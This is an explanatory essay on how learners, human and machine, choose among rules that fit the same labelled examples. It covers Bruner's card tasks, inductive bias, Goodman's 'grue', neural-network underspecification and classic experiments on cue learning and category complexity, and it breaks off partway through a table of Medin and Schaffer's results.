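# How learners choose category criteria from examples, and why trained systems can settle on different concepts

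## What labelled examples leave open

Concept learning is using labelled examples to work out how to sort new things. A child hears her parents call three or four animals "dog" and then uses the word for others. A programmer gives a computer thousands of photographs marked "dog" or "no dog" and expects it to sort new ones. Psychologists study this process in people, computer scientists study it in machines as supervised learning, and philosophers treat it as part of the problem of induction. All three face the difficulty that many rules fit any finite set of examples but classify other cases differently, so the examples alone do not settle which rule to use.

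The choice of criteria matters because people sort things in order to draw further conclusions about them, and if they sort wrongly, those conclusions go wrong too. In *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*, Lyle (1974) gives the example of someone who sees a red, shiny, roundish thing with a stem, takes it for an apple, and then expects it to have brown seeds in the middle and to bruise if it falls.

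### Eighty-one cards

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used a deck of cards to study how people search for a rule. Each card shows one, two or three figures of one shape (square, cross or circle) and one colour (red, black or green), inside one, two or three borders. These four attributes, with three values each, give 3^4 = 81 combinations, and each combination appears once. Lyle, who used the deck with student nurses at Algonquin College, arranged the cards in nine rows of nine.

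The experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "three green figures", and shows the learner one card that fits it. The learner then picks more cards and finds out whether each one fits the rule. The *category* is the set of cards to which the label applies, which under this rule contains nine cards. The *intended concept* is the rule the experimenter means to teach. The learner's *criterion* is the feature or rule the learner actually uses to decide whether a card belongs to the category, and it may not match the intended concept. A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule, and the *hypothesis space* is all the rules the learner can consider.

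Suppose the learner considers only conjunctive rules, which join features with "and". For each attribute, such a rule either requires one of the three values or leaves the attribute unrestricted, which makes four options. Four attributes therefore give 4^4 = 256 rules. One of them restricts nothing and matches every card in the deck, so 255 remain. Of these, 12 name a single feature, 54 name two, 108 name three, and 81 name all four and match only one card each.

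The experimenter shows three green squares inside one border and says the card belongs. A rule that accepts this card must, for each attribute, either require the card's value or ignore the attribute. That leaves 2^4 - 1 = 15 rules, which is also Lyle's figure, so one label eliminates 240 of the 255 rules. A second positive card, three green circles inside one border, eliminates every rule that requires squares, leaving seven.

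This fast progress depends on the learner's assumption that the rule is conjunctive, which nothing on the cards guarantees. The experimenter might have in mind "red or square", or "an odd number of borders unless the figures are black", or a list of 30 cards drawn at random. If any subset of the deck may be the category, there are 2^81 hypotheses, about 2.4 million billion billion. The first label rules out half of them, leaving 2^80.

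The subsets that fit the label also don't help the learner predict whether an unseen card belongs to the category. Each subset that contains the card can be paired with one that differs only in leaving it out, and both fit the label. So the card is in exactly half of the remaining subsets. This stays true however many other cards the learner sees labelled. After seeing labels for 80 of the 81 cards, the learner still has two subsets left, one with the last card and one without.

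### Why a learner needs a bias

From the same label, the learner could infer a great deal when only conjunctive rules were allowed, but nothing about the other cards when any subset was allowed. The difference shows up in how many of the surviving rules include a new card. Of the fifteen conjunctive rules, seven include a card that differs from the first only in its borders. Three include a card that shares two attributes with the first, one includes a card that shares one attribute, and none include a card that shares no attributes. The learner therefore generalises more readily to similar cards than to dissimilar ones. When any subset is allowed, half of the surviving rules include any given unseen card, however much or little it resembles the first.

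The learner can therefore generalise only because it doesn't consider most subsets. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner that relies only on consistency with its examples can do no more than repeat them. He called the missing ingredient "bias", which he defined, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict consistency with the instances. *Inductive bias* is thus a neutral term for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples.

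Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias from procedural bias. In the card example, a representational bias limits the rules the learner can express, for instance to conjunctions. A procedural bias affects how the learner searches those rules, for instance by trying one-feature rules first and stopping at the first that fits. Two learners that can express the same 255 rules can settle on different criteria if they try the rules in different orders.

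The no-free-lunch theorem extends the point to every learning method. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a compact special case of David Wolpert's theorem. If every way of labelling the items is equally likely, then any method, trained on any examples, mislabels on average (k - 1)/k of the unseen items, where k is the number of labels. With two labels, that is half. A method can beat guessing only if some labellings are more likely than others and the method favours those.

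One popular bias is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest rule that fits. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that, by the theorem, a bias towards simplicity brings no gain when averaged over all possible targets. Some writers go further and conclude that no general-purpose learning method can exist, and that researchers should therefore build a separate one for each domain.

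That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem averages over a very odd set of problems. A labelling of the deck can be written as a string of 81 ones and zeros. A formal measure of the string's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Because there are far fewer short programs than strings, fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string itself. Nearly all the "rules" in the average are therefore arbitrary lists, which no learner could work out from a sample and hardly anyone would want to teach.

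*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) builds on this fact. The paper argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, that the biases of neural networks suit this structure, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning wherever the true labelling is simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* similarly accepts that a simplicity bias can do far better than chance if there is reason to expect a target below the maximum complexity. This reply is convincing, but it rests on a claim about the world rather than a theorem. The claim concerns performance over many problems, so a learner cannot use it to choose among several simple rules in a particular case.

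### Cards that tell the rules apart

Suppose the intended concept is "three green figures", and the experimenter labels 45 cards from the deck. She labels all nine cards with three green figures "yes" and all 36 cards whose figures are neither green nor three in number "no". The learner has now seen more than half the deck, and three conjunctive rules still fit every label: "green", "three figures", and "green and three figures". If the learner may also use "or", then "green or three figures" fits as well.

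The 36 cards that she left out are *diagnostic cases*, items on which rules that agree on all the training examples give different answers. Eighteen of them are green with one or two figures, and eighteen show three figures in red or black. One card of each sort is enough to separate the four rules:

| Card | "green" | "three figures" | "green and three figures" | "green or three figures" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
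| One green square | yes | no | no | yes |
| Three red squares | no | yes | no | yes |

Two well-chosen cards do what 45 others could not, mainly because they break the pairing of colour and number that held throughout the first set.

Occam's razor is of limited help here. It rules out nearly all of the 2^36 (about 69 billion) subsets that still fit the 45 labels. But "green" and "three figures" are equally short, so a learner who wants the simplest rule must choose between them on some other ground. Either choice will be wrong, because the experimenter meant the longer rule.

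### Grue

So far "simple" has meant "short", but the length of a rule depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) showed that this is a serious problem. His "new riddle of induction" starts from the observation that some generalisations are supported by their instances and others are not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in this room are third sons. The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot explain why one is good and the other bad.

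Goodman then makes the problem harder. A gemmologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t*, and all of them were green. Let a thing be *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour, because the definition sorts stones partly by when someone first looks at them.) All the emeralds she has examined are therefore grue as well as green. If support is a matter of counting instances, her records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the hypotheses differ on the first new emerald she examines after *t*, which will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. One can make up any number of such predicates, each with its own odd prediction.

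Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a time depends on which colour words a language treats as basic. Most people first object to "grue" because its definition, unlike that of "green", mentions a time. Rudolf Carnap proposed roughly this test in 1947, when he said that a predicate fit for induction should need no reference to particular times or places. Goodman replied with a second word, *bleen*. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need to mention a time to define "green". For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties, so no test of form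 can favour one of them.

The same trick works on the cards, with the number of borders in place of time. Call a card "gred" if it is green with one border or red with more than one, and "reen" if it is red with one border or green with more than one. A learner who describes colours as gred, reen and black can describe all 81 cards and also has 255 conjunctive rules, but 32 of those rules pick out sets of cards that no conjunctive rule in ordinary English picks out. If the experimenter shows only cards with one border, "green" and "gred" fit equally well, and each is a single word in its own language. Told to choose the shorter rule, the English speaker will choose "green" and the other learner will choose "gred". The first green card with two borders will distinguish the two rules, because it is green but not gred.

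The theory of Kolmogorov complexity offers a partial remedy, because changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for a very long string, but for 81 labels it can easily outweigh the difference in length between the programs for "green" and "gred".

Goodman's own solution relies instead on how people have used predicates in the past. People have made and acted on many generalisations about green things and almost none about grue things, so "green" is, in his term, better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses conflict but have done equally well so far, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. This describes how people do choose and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is not meant to justify the choice in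 any deeper way. (Saul Kripke's puzzle about what it is to follow a rule is closely related.) The account also makes the choice depend on the learner's past. Nearly everyone may find "grue" contrived because people who share a language share most of that past, but other learners need not share it.

### How a machine learns from the cards

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. To sort the deck, a small network might take twelve numbers as input, one for each value of each attribute. For example, the input for green would be 1 if the card is green and 0 if it isn't. The network would then return one number, which the programmer reads as an estimate of how likely the card is to belong to the category.

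Training usually begins with random weights. The computer runs labelled cards through the formula, measures how far the output is from the correct labels, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats these steps, often many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule into the network. The procedure responds only to the error on the training cards, so any criterion that reduces that error is sufficient.

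The network still has an inductive bias. It comes from the layout of the formula, the starting weights and the way the computer adjusts them, and the programmer may not know what it favours. The usual check is to score the trained network on labelled examples held back from training. If those examples come from the careless experimenter's 45 cards, a network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by number both get full marks. Researchers call this *underspecification*.

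A language model is a large neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can learn from new examples in two different ways. The first, *fine-tuning*, is further training on a smaller set of examples. The procedure is the same as above, except that the weights start at their values from the earlier training, so everything the model has already learned becomes part of its bias.

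*In-context learning* does not change a model's weights, so the model retains nothing once the prompt is gone. The prompt describes a few cards with their labels, then a new card without one, and the model continues the text with a label. When several rules fit the labelled cards, which one the model follows must depend on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. People wrote most of the training text, so "green" appears in it far more often than "grue", which gives the model something like Goodman's entrenchment. This does not help it choose between "green" and "three figures", because both are ordinary English.

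## How people search for the rule

People search for the rule without listing all 255 candidates in their heads and crossing them off. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin studied this search with two procedures. In the selection procedure, which the card task in the previous section follows, the learner picks the next card, so researchers can observe how she looks for evidence. In the reception procedure, the experimenter chooses the cards and their order, and the learner says what she thinks the rule is as each card appears. This lets researchers study how people use evidence they did not choose.

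### Choosing the next card

Suppose again that the rule is "three green figures" and that the experimenter has shown a card with three green squares inside one border. Fifteen conjunctive rules fit this card. *A Study of Thinking* describes four ways to search for the right one.

In *simultaneous scanning*, the learner keeps all fifteen rules in mind and picks a card that splits them as evenly as possible. This makes full use of each card but requires a lot of memory, and according to Lyle, nobody in the research behind *A Study of Thinking* was found to use it.

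In *successive scanning*, the learner tests one rule at a time. Suppose she guesses "green" and picks a card with one green circle inside two borders. The answer is no, which eliminates only "green", because the card would also get a no under each of the other fourteen possible rules. She then guesses another rule, and may later pick a card whose answer she could have worked out from earlier answers.

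In *conservative focusing*, the learner keeps the first card as a reference point, called the focus card, and changes one attribute at a time instead of guessing at whole rules. If the new card still belongs to the category, that attribute doesn't matter. Otherwise, the attribute is part of the rule.

| Card chosen | Answer | What follows | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three green squares, two borders | yes | borders don't matter | 7 |
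| Three green circles, one border | yes | shape doesn't matter | 3 |
| Three red squares, one border | no | colour matters | 2 |
| Two green squares, one border | no | number matters | 1 |

Four choices are always enough, because there are four attributes. No strategy can guarantee an answer in three, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight rules and there are fifteen. The first choice leaves either seven or eight rules. A learner who focuses therefore gets the same near-even splits as the simultaneous scanner, without having to think about the fifteen rules.

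*Focus gambling* changes two or more attributes at once. If the learner picks three green circles inside two borders, the answer is yes, and that one choice cuts the possible rules from fifteen to three. If she picks three red circles inside one border, the answer is no. She then knows only that colour, shape or both matter, and twelve rules remain. Gambling can't reduce the average number of choices if all fifteen rules are equally likely, although Lyle expected it to. A double change then gets a yes only one time in five, and conservative focusing already has the lowest possible average, just under four choices. Gambling makes sense for a learner who has reason to expect a short rule, because a double change gets a yes half the time if the rule names a single feature.

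These are ideal strategies, and a learner need not have one consciously in mind. McGlynn (1967) explains in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment* that researchers work out which choices each ideal strategy would require and compare a person's sequence of choices with them. Real sequences do not always match. In a pilot study, Lyle classed 16 of 29 people under another strategy, in which they picked cards they hoped would belong to the category and then looked for what the ones that did had in common.

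### When the experimenter picks the cards

In the reception procedure the learner can't choose cards that differ in only one attribute, so her first guess and how she revises it matter most. Bruner and his colleagues distinguished two policies. A *wholist* takes all the attributes of the first positive card as her hypothesis, here "three green squares inside one border". A *partist* takes only some of them, such as "green".

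The wholist revises her hypothesis only when a card that belongs doesn't fit it. She then keeps only the features that the card and the hypothesis share. For example, if a card with three green circles inside one border belongs, she drops "squares" from her hypothesis. If the true rule is conjunctive and she has made no mistakes, her hypothesis always contains every feature that the rule requires, so she never wrongly accepts a card.

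The partist's guess may include a card that does not belong, as "green" might, or exclude a card that does. Either way, she needs a new hypothesis that fits all the cards so far, and she has to remember those cards to find one. The wholist doesn't need to remember them, because her current hypothesis already sums up everything she has learned from the positive cards.

People in *A Study of Thinking* started with the whole card on well over half of the problems, and wholists solved more of their problems than partists. The book reports a similar pattern in selection when people had to work from memory, without the board. Scanners needed more choices than before, while focusers managed about as well. But when McGlynn had people work in pairs, letting some pairs use paper and pencil made no difference. Perhaps two people can together remember enough to do without notes.

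The two policies can also lead to different rules from the same evidence. For example, the careless experimenter's 45 cards fit "green", "three figures" and "green and three figures" equally well. A wholist sees nine positive cards, drops shape and borders along the way, and ends with "green and three figures", which is what the experimenter meant. A partist who began with "green" keeps it, because no card conflicts with it. But the wholist was right by luck. If the experimenter had meant "green" and labelled the cards the same way, the wholist's rule would have been wrong and the partist's right.

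### Sudden learning

The strategies above assume that a person has a definite hypothesis at each moment. In the 1960s, the psychologist Marvin Levine found a way to check this without asking the person. Each of his displays showed two letters that differed in shape, colour, size and position, and the person pointed to one. The rule was a single feature, such as "the black one" or "the one on the left", so there were eight possible hypotheses.

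After a display with feedback, Levine gave four "blank trials", displays on which he did not say whether the choice was right. Without feedback, the person had no reason to change hypotheses. Levine arranged the four displays so that each of the eight hypotheses would produce a different sequence of left and right choices. Four choices can form sixteen sequences, so someone choosing at random would produce one of those eight about half the time. Levine's participants did so more than nine times in ten. They also nearly always kept their hypothesis when he next said "right" and dropped it when he said "wrong".

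The method also estimates how many hypotheses a person is still considering. Clement (1972), in *Evidence for serial learning of multiple cues in concept identification*, reports that in Levine's experiments the number fell from eight at the start to about three after the third piece of feedback. By then, a person with perfect memory would have one left if the displays were well chosen, while a person who used only the latest feedback would still have four. Levine's participants therefore remembered some of the earlier feedback but not all of it.

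Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso drew a stronger conclusion, that people learn such rules all at once. In their model, a person who hasn't found the rule is right only by chance, or half the time if there are two categories. Each time she is wrong, she tries another *cue*, an attribute she could sort by. Once she finds a relevant one, she makes no more mistakes.

A group's average score usually rises smoothly, whether its members learn gradually or, as *Mathematical concept formation in children* points out, switch suddenly on different trials. To tell these apart, researchers can line up everyone's answers by their last error and look only at the answers before it. If learning is sudden, accuracy should be flat across those answers.

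Bower and Trabasso also tested the idea by swapping the answers. If a person made an error after five or ten trials, they reversed the two categories, so that every A became a B. A person who had been gradually learning the original answers should then have been at a disadvantage. Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, recall that these people made about as many errors before solving the problem as people whose answers never changed.

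The model fits some other results less well. *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task* reports that an all-or-none model could account for most of the data from a series of studies with children, but that performance usually changed somewhat in the last stretch before the children reached the criterion. Adults also keep getting faster at answering for several trials after their last error. Levine took this as a sign that they were still discarding rival hypotheses. Clement suggested that they had only one hypothesis and were growing more confident in it.

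### Two cues that work equally well

Suppose every slide in the category shows a square on a red background, and every other slide shows a circle on a blue one. A person can sort all the slides correctly by either shape or background colour, just as they could use either colour or number on the careless experimenter's cards.

In a 1966 experiment, Trabasso and Bower studied what leads people to use one cue rather than another. Students at the University of California sorted cards that varied in five ways, including the shape of a figure and whether a dot appeared above or below it. For some students only the shape predicted the category, and for others only the dot's position did. For a third group, the two cues varied together and each predicted the category perfectly.

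The theory gives each cue a weight, its *salience*. The chance that a person tries a particular cue after an error is that cue's weight divided by the total weight of all available cues. If only that cue is relevant, this is also the person's chance of solving the problem after any given error. From the students' errors, Trabasso and Bower estimated this chance as 0.164 for shape and 0.095 for the dot, so shape was easier to notice. If both cues are relevant, trying either one solves the problem, and the two chances should add up to 0.259. The observed figure was 0.239, not significantly different. The students averaged about six errors with shape alone, ten with the dot alone and four with both. *Component learning*, which extends the theory to four categories, also predicts performance from the rates at which other people learned single cues.

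People solve a problem faster when either of two cues works, but they don't necessarily learn both. If people tried one cue at a time and stopped at the first that worked, about 63 percent of the third group would have settled on shape, 37 percent on the dot, and nobody on both.

People also remember some of the cues they have ruled out, so salience is not the whole explanation. For another group, Trabasso and Bower switched the relevant cue between shape and dot. On every second error, they told the student she was correct and changed the rule to make that true. Someone with no memory should find this as easy as having both cues relevant throughout, since whichever of the two she chooses will soon become the right one. But these students were told they were wrong nearly seven times on average, compared with about four for the group with both cues relevant. Trabasso and Bower concluded that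 after an error people compare the card with the one before it, rule out any cue that would have given inconsistent answers, and only later forget that they ruled it out. The cue a person settles on therefore depends partly on the order of the cards.

Some people do learn both cues. In their book *Attention in Learning* (1968), Trabasso and Bower explained this by supposing that a person draws a small sample of cues after an error and tests them together. Let *s* be the size of the sample, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the chances of drawing shape and dot on any one draw. As Clement sets out the model, the proportion of people who learn shape alone is

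*P*(shape only) = [*a*₁ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)] × (1 − *a*₂)^(*s* − 1)

The fraction at the front of the formula is the chance that the person reaches the solution through shape rather than the dot. The rest is the chance that none of her other draws was the dot. Swapping *a*₁ and *a*₂ gives the formula for learning only the dot, and everyone else learns both cues. If *a*₁ is 0.16 and *a*₂ is 0.10, then with a sample of one, 62 percent of people learn only shape, 38 percent learn only the dot and nobody learns both. With a sample of three, the figures are about 50, 27 and 23 percent.

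One of Trabasso and Bower's own results did not fit the original model, which allowed new cues into the sample only after an error. After people had given ten correct answers in a row, Trabasso and Bower had some of them continue for another fifty trials. The share who knew both cues rose from 17 to 46 percent, even though these people were no longer making errors. Trabasso and Bower had to add a way for new cues to replace discarded ones while the person was answering correctly.

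Clement asked when people learn the second of two cues that both predict the answer. His slides had a red or blue background, a circle or a square, vertical or horizontal lines, and a dot at the top or bottom. For each person, two of these attributes varied together and predicted the answer, and the other two were irrelevant. Everyone continued until they had given fifteen correct answers in a row, then wrote down their rule and sorted slides that showed one feature at a time, such as a circle alone. These slides were diagnostic cases, because someone who had learned only colour would not know how to sort the circle.

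Half of the 92 people worked without interruption. The other half pressed a button when they thought they had the answer, stated it, and carried on without hearing whether it was right.

| Group and moment | Knew one cue | Knew both |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted, at the end | 28 | 18 |
| Interrupted, on announcing a solution | 41 | 5 |
| Interrupted, at the end | 27 | 19 |

Judging by their written answers, about three in five people finished with a perfect run but only one of the two cues. The relevant pair varied from person to person, so the totals can't be used to tell which attributes people preferred. Of the nineteen people in the interrupted group who finished with both cues, fourteen had picked up the second after they thought they had solved the problem. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people test a sample of cues together. If both cues had been in the sample, no card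 could have eliminated either, so both should still have been in it when the person announced a solution. Clement concluded that most people try one cue at a time and that some notice another later.

The count of five is uncertain because it relies on what people wrote, and some may have known more when they announced than they wrote down. At the end of the experiment, another five people in that group wrote down one cue but sorted the single-feature slides by both. Clement was also puzzled that the interrupted people who learned both cues had made unusually few errors. He thought this was probably chance, but conceded that if the interruption had changed how people searched, his main finding would be in doubt. Almost equal numbers in the two groups ended with both cues, which is somewhat reassuring.

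What a person has already learned can also affect which feature she uses. If she has learned that shape predicts the answer and the experimenter then adds a colour that predicts it equally well, she may learn little about the colour, an effect psychologists call *blocking*. The category's name might also influence her choice. *Redundant Relevant Cues* proposes a test in which all the positive examples are yellow balloons that someone has stretched. It predicts that people will attend to the stretching if the category concerns inflating the balloon, but will differ in which feature they pick if the category has the meaningless name "alpha".

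### Testing a guess

Peter Wason's *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960) examined whether people who can choose their own tests discover that they have settled on the wrong rule. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

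In Wason's experiment, students tried to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set fit. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, was told yes each time and announced the guess. Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. The set 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the student's rule but fits Wason's. Someone who tries only sets that fit their guess will never try such a set.

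Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that testing cases that fit one's hypothesis, which they called the positive test strategy, is not the same as avoiding refutation. They were replying to the many readers who took Wason's results as evidence that people seek to confirm what they already believe. Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. In Wason's task, the guess was "up by two" and the rule was "increasing numbers". Everything that goes up by two is also increasing, so no positive test could refute the guess. If the guess had been "increasing numbers" and the rule "up by two", only positive tests could have refuted it.

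When the guess and the rule partly overlap, either kind of test can show that the guess is wrong, and a positive test is usually more likely to do so if the category is rare. Suppose the rule is "three figures inside one border" and the learner guesses "three green figures". Each covers nine cards, and they share three. If she tests one of the nine cards that fit her guess, she has a six in nine chance of finding that she is wrong. If she tests one of the other 72 cards in the deck, her chance is six in 72. Most everyday categories cover a small part of the things around us, so Klayman and Ha have a good case that the habit of positive testing is sensible. It fails when the guess is too narrow, and the learner has no direct way of knowing when this is the case.

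The wholist strategy almost guarantees a hypothesis that is too narrow. Conservative focusing overcomes this because each card the learner chooses violates the current hypothesis in one respect. A learner who changes the squares to circles tests a card that doesn't fit the hypothesis, which Wason's students mostly failed to do with their own hypotheses.

### Where the search breaks down

All these experiments use material that suits explicit hypotheses, with short rules and a few attributes that are easy to name. The good strategies work less well when people don't expect the kind of rule being used. In McGlynn's experiment, pairs of people had more difficulty with a rule such as "red or triangle, but not both" than with "red triangle", and they used focusing less. A wholist's strategy fails on a rule of that kind because two cards that belong may have nothing relevant in common. Complex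 tasks also don't fit a simple account of trial and error. In one such task, Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification*, found that neither how often people were wrong nor exactly what feedback they received was a major factor in whether they found the rule. Their results suggest that people draw hypotheses from organised families rather than picking them singly at random.

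People can often sort things correctly without being able to say how. Clark Hull showed this in 1920 by having people learn which nonsense syllable went with which Chinese character. They could usually choose the right syllable before they could state a general rule for choosing it. Hislop (1970), in *Cue-Sampling Strategies and the Role of Verbal Hypotheses in Concept Identification*, notes that almost anyone can pick out the chairs in a set of pictures, but twenty volunteers did badly when he asked them to do a very similar task from written rules.

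Hislop compared people's stated rules with their sorting by having them state a rule on every trial, either before or after they sorted the card. In his early experiments with complex cards, people who sorted first got more cards right than their stated rules would have, so they were using something their rules left out. People who stated a rule first did no better than their rules predicted, and worse than the other group. Having to state the rule first had apparently made them rely on it and neglect whatever else they could have used.

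Hislop suggests that in everyday life people often learn about many individual cases and put a rule together from them later, if at all. He expects that stating hypotheses first would have little effect where people already test explicit hypotheses routinely.

Even with Clement's slides, which had four plainly visible attributes, the rule people wrote down did not always match how they sorted. Of his 92 participants, six wrote down one cue but sorted single-feature slides by both, and two wrote down both cues but sorted by one.

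## How people weigh the rules that fit

When several rules fit the examples, people favor some over others. They find some rules easier to learn, judge new cases partly by how similar they are to cases they remember, and consider why someone chose to show them these examples.

### Short rules

Eight of Bruner's cards show one or two squares or circles, in green or red, inside a single border. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight as the category. Many of these follow rules of the same form applied to different features, such as "green" and "square". In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins grouped the 70 into six types.

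In the table, G stands for green, S for square and O for one figure. A prime means "not", letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or".

| Type | Cards that belong | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| I | green cards | G |
| II | green squares and red circles | GS + G′S′ |
| III | green cards with one figure, and cards with two squares | GO + SO′ |
| IV | cards with at least two of the features green, square and one figure | G(S + O) + SO |
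| V | green cards except the one with two circles, plus the card with two red circles | G(S + O) + G′S′O′ |
| VI | cards with exactly one or all three of those features | G(SO + S′O′) + G′(SO′ + S′O) |

People made the fewest errors on type I and the next fewest on type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equal, and type VI was the hardest. This order stayed the same over three sessions in *Classification errors and response times over multiple distributed sessions*, where people sorted flasks that varied in size, shape and colour.

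The number of relevant features explains part of this order, since type I depends on one feature, type II on two and the others on all three. It doesn't explain why type VI is harder than types III, IV and V. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed that difficulty depends on the length of the shortest formula for the category. He called this length *Boolean complexity* and counted every mention of a feature. "Green squares or green circles" has four mentions but shortens to "green", so its complexity is 1. Feldman gave the six types complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty.

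He then tested the idea on 41 types of category, including the original six. His 215 participants learned to recognise species of "amoeba" that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For each species, a screen showed every possible amoeba, with members in the upper half and the rest in the lower half. The screen went blank after a fixed time (for example, ten seconds when two of eight amoebas were members), and people then sorted them all from memory.

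Accuracy fell as complexity rose, and people did better when the smaller group was labeled "examples". Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Within families of similar categories, complexity alone explained between 37 and 98 percent of the variation, but some families had only three or four types, and a straight line easily fits so few points.

The advantage of labelling the smaller group may also explain why people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. Psychologists knew of this preference in the 1960s, and many treated it as basic. "Red or square" divides the cards exactly as "green and circle" does, with the labels swapped, so the two rules are equally complex. Feldman argued that "or" rules are harder only because they usually put the label on the larger group.

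### Which words may the rule use?

Feldman used an approximate method to shorten his formulas, and two of them can be shortened further. The formulas in the table above use only four mentions for type III and five for type IV. With these counts, formula length no longer matches difficulty exactly, because type III should be as easy as type II, but people find it harder.

A more serious problem is that the length of a formula depends on the words available. A learner who has a single word for "one or the other but not both", as programmers do, can express that rule in a shorter formula than a learner who has no such word.

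| Type | Feldman's length | Shortest with "and", "or", "not" | Shortest with "one but not both" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Type VI, the hardest for people, is now simpler than types III and IV. This is the same difficulty that Goodman raised with "grue".

People do seem to lack the extra word, or at least not to use it readily. McGlynn's pairs struggled with "red or triangle, but not both". But a theorist who picks the vocabulary because it predicts what people find hard can't then count those predictions as a success. The vocabulary needs support from elsewhere. The features need it too, since research of this kind, as Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe it, measures a concept's complexity when expressed in simple perceptual features. (This is Noah Goodman, a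 cognitive scientist, not the philosopher of "grue".)

Feldman's results show which divisions of the amoebas people find easy to learn and remember, not how people choose among rules. His participants saw every amoeba with its label, so only one division was correct. People may also prefer the shorter of two rules that both fit, but showing this would take separate evidence.

### Remembered cases

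In *The logic of human learning*, a comment on Feldman's paper, Chater (2000) asked how far the result would extend beyond categories with such definitions. Many everyday categories, such as Hislop's chairs, have no obvious short formula. Perhaps people sort such things without using a rule.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people store individual examples, or *exemplars*, and classify a new item by its similarity to them. They gave each feature a number between 0 and 1 for how similar two items still seem when they differ on that feature. The similarity of two items is the product of these numbers over all the features on which they differ, and it is 1 if they match completely. If *S*ᴬ is the new item's total similarity to the remembered members of category A, and *S*ᴮ its total similarity to those of category B, then

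*P*(A) = *S*ᴬ / (*S*ᴬ + *S*ᴮ)

In one of their examples, a person has learned three members of each category. Each card shows a figure that is red or blue, a triangle or a circle, large or small, and on the left or right. A new card shows a small blue triangle on the left. Suppose each difference multiplies similarity by 0.3.

| Remembered card | Category | Differs from the new card in | Similarity |
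|---|---|---|---|
| Large red triangle, left | A | colour, size | 0.09 |
| Large red triangle, right | A | colour, size, position | 0.027 |
| Small blue circle, left | A | shape | 0.3 |
| Small blue circle, right | B | shape, position | 0.09 |
| Large blue circle, left | B | shape, size | 0.09 |
| Small red triangle, right | B | colour, position | 0.09 |

The totals are 0.417 for A and 0.27 for B, so the person should answer "A" with a probability of 0.417 / 0.687, or 61 percent. Most of A's total comes from a single close match, the small blue circle on the left.

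A *prototype* theory instead assumes that people compare a new item with a typical member of each category, made up of that category's most common features. Here the prototypes are a large red triangle on the left for A and a small blue circle on the right for B. The new card shares two features with each, so if all four features count equally, the person has no reason to prefer either category.

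Multiplying also lets one difference outweigh many similarities. In Medin and Schaffer's example, a mannequin looks like a person in many ways, but nobody takes it for one. If being alive matters enough, a mismatch on that feature brings the overall similarity close to zero.

### A test against prototypes

In one experiment, Medin and Schaffer had 32 people learn nine cards. The cards had four features with two values each, written here as 1 and 0. The physical features the digits represented varied from person to person, so no colour or shape could account for the results.

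| Category A | Mean errors | Category B | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 4.9 | 1100 | 5.5 |
| 1010 | 3.3 | 0110 | 5.2 |
| 1011 | 3.2 | 0001 | 3.9 |
| 1101 | 4.8 | 0000 | 3.1 |
| 0111 | 4.5 | | |

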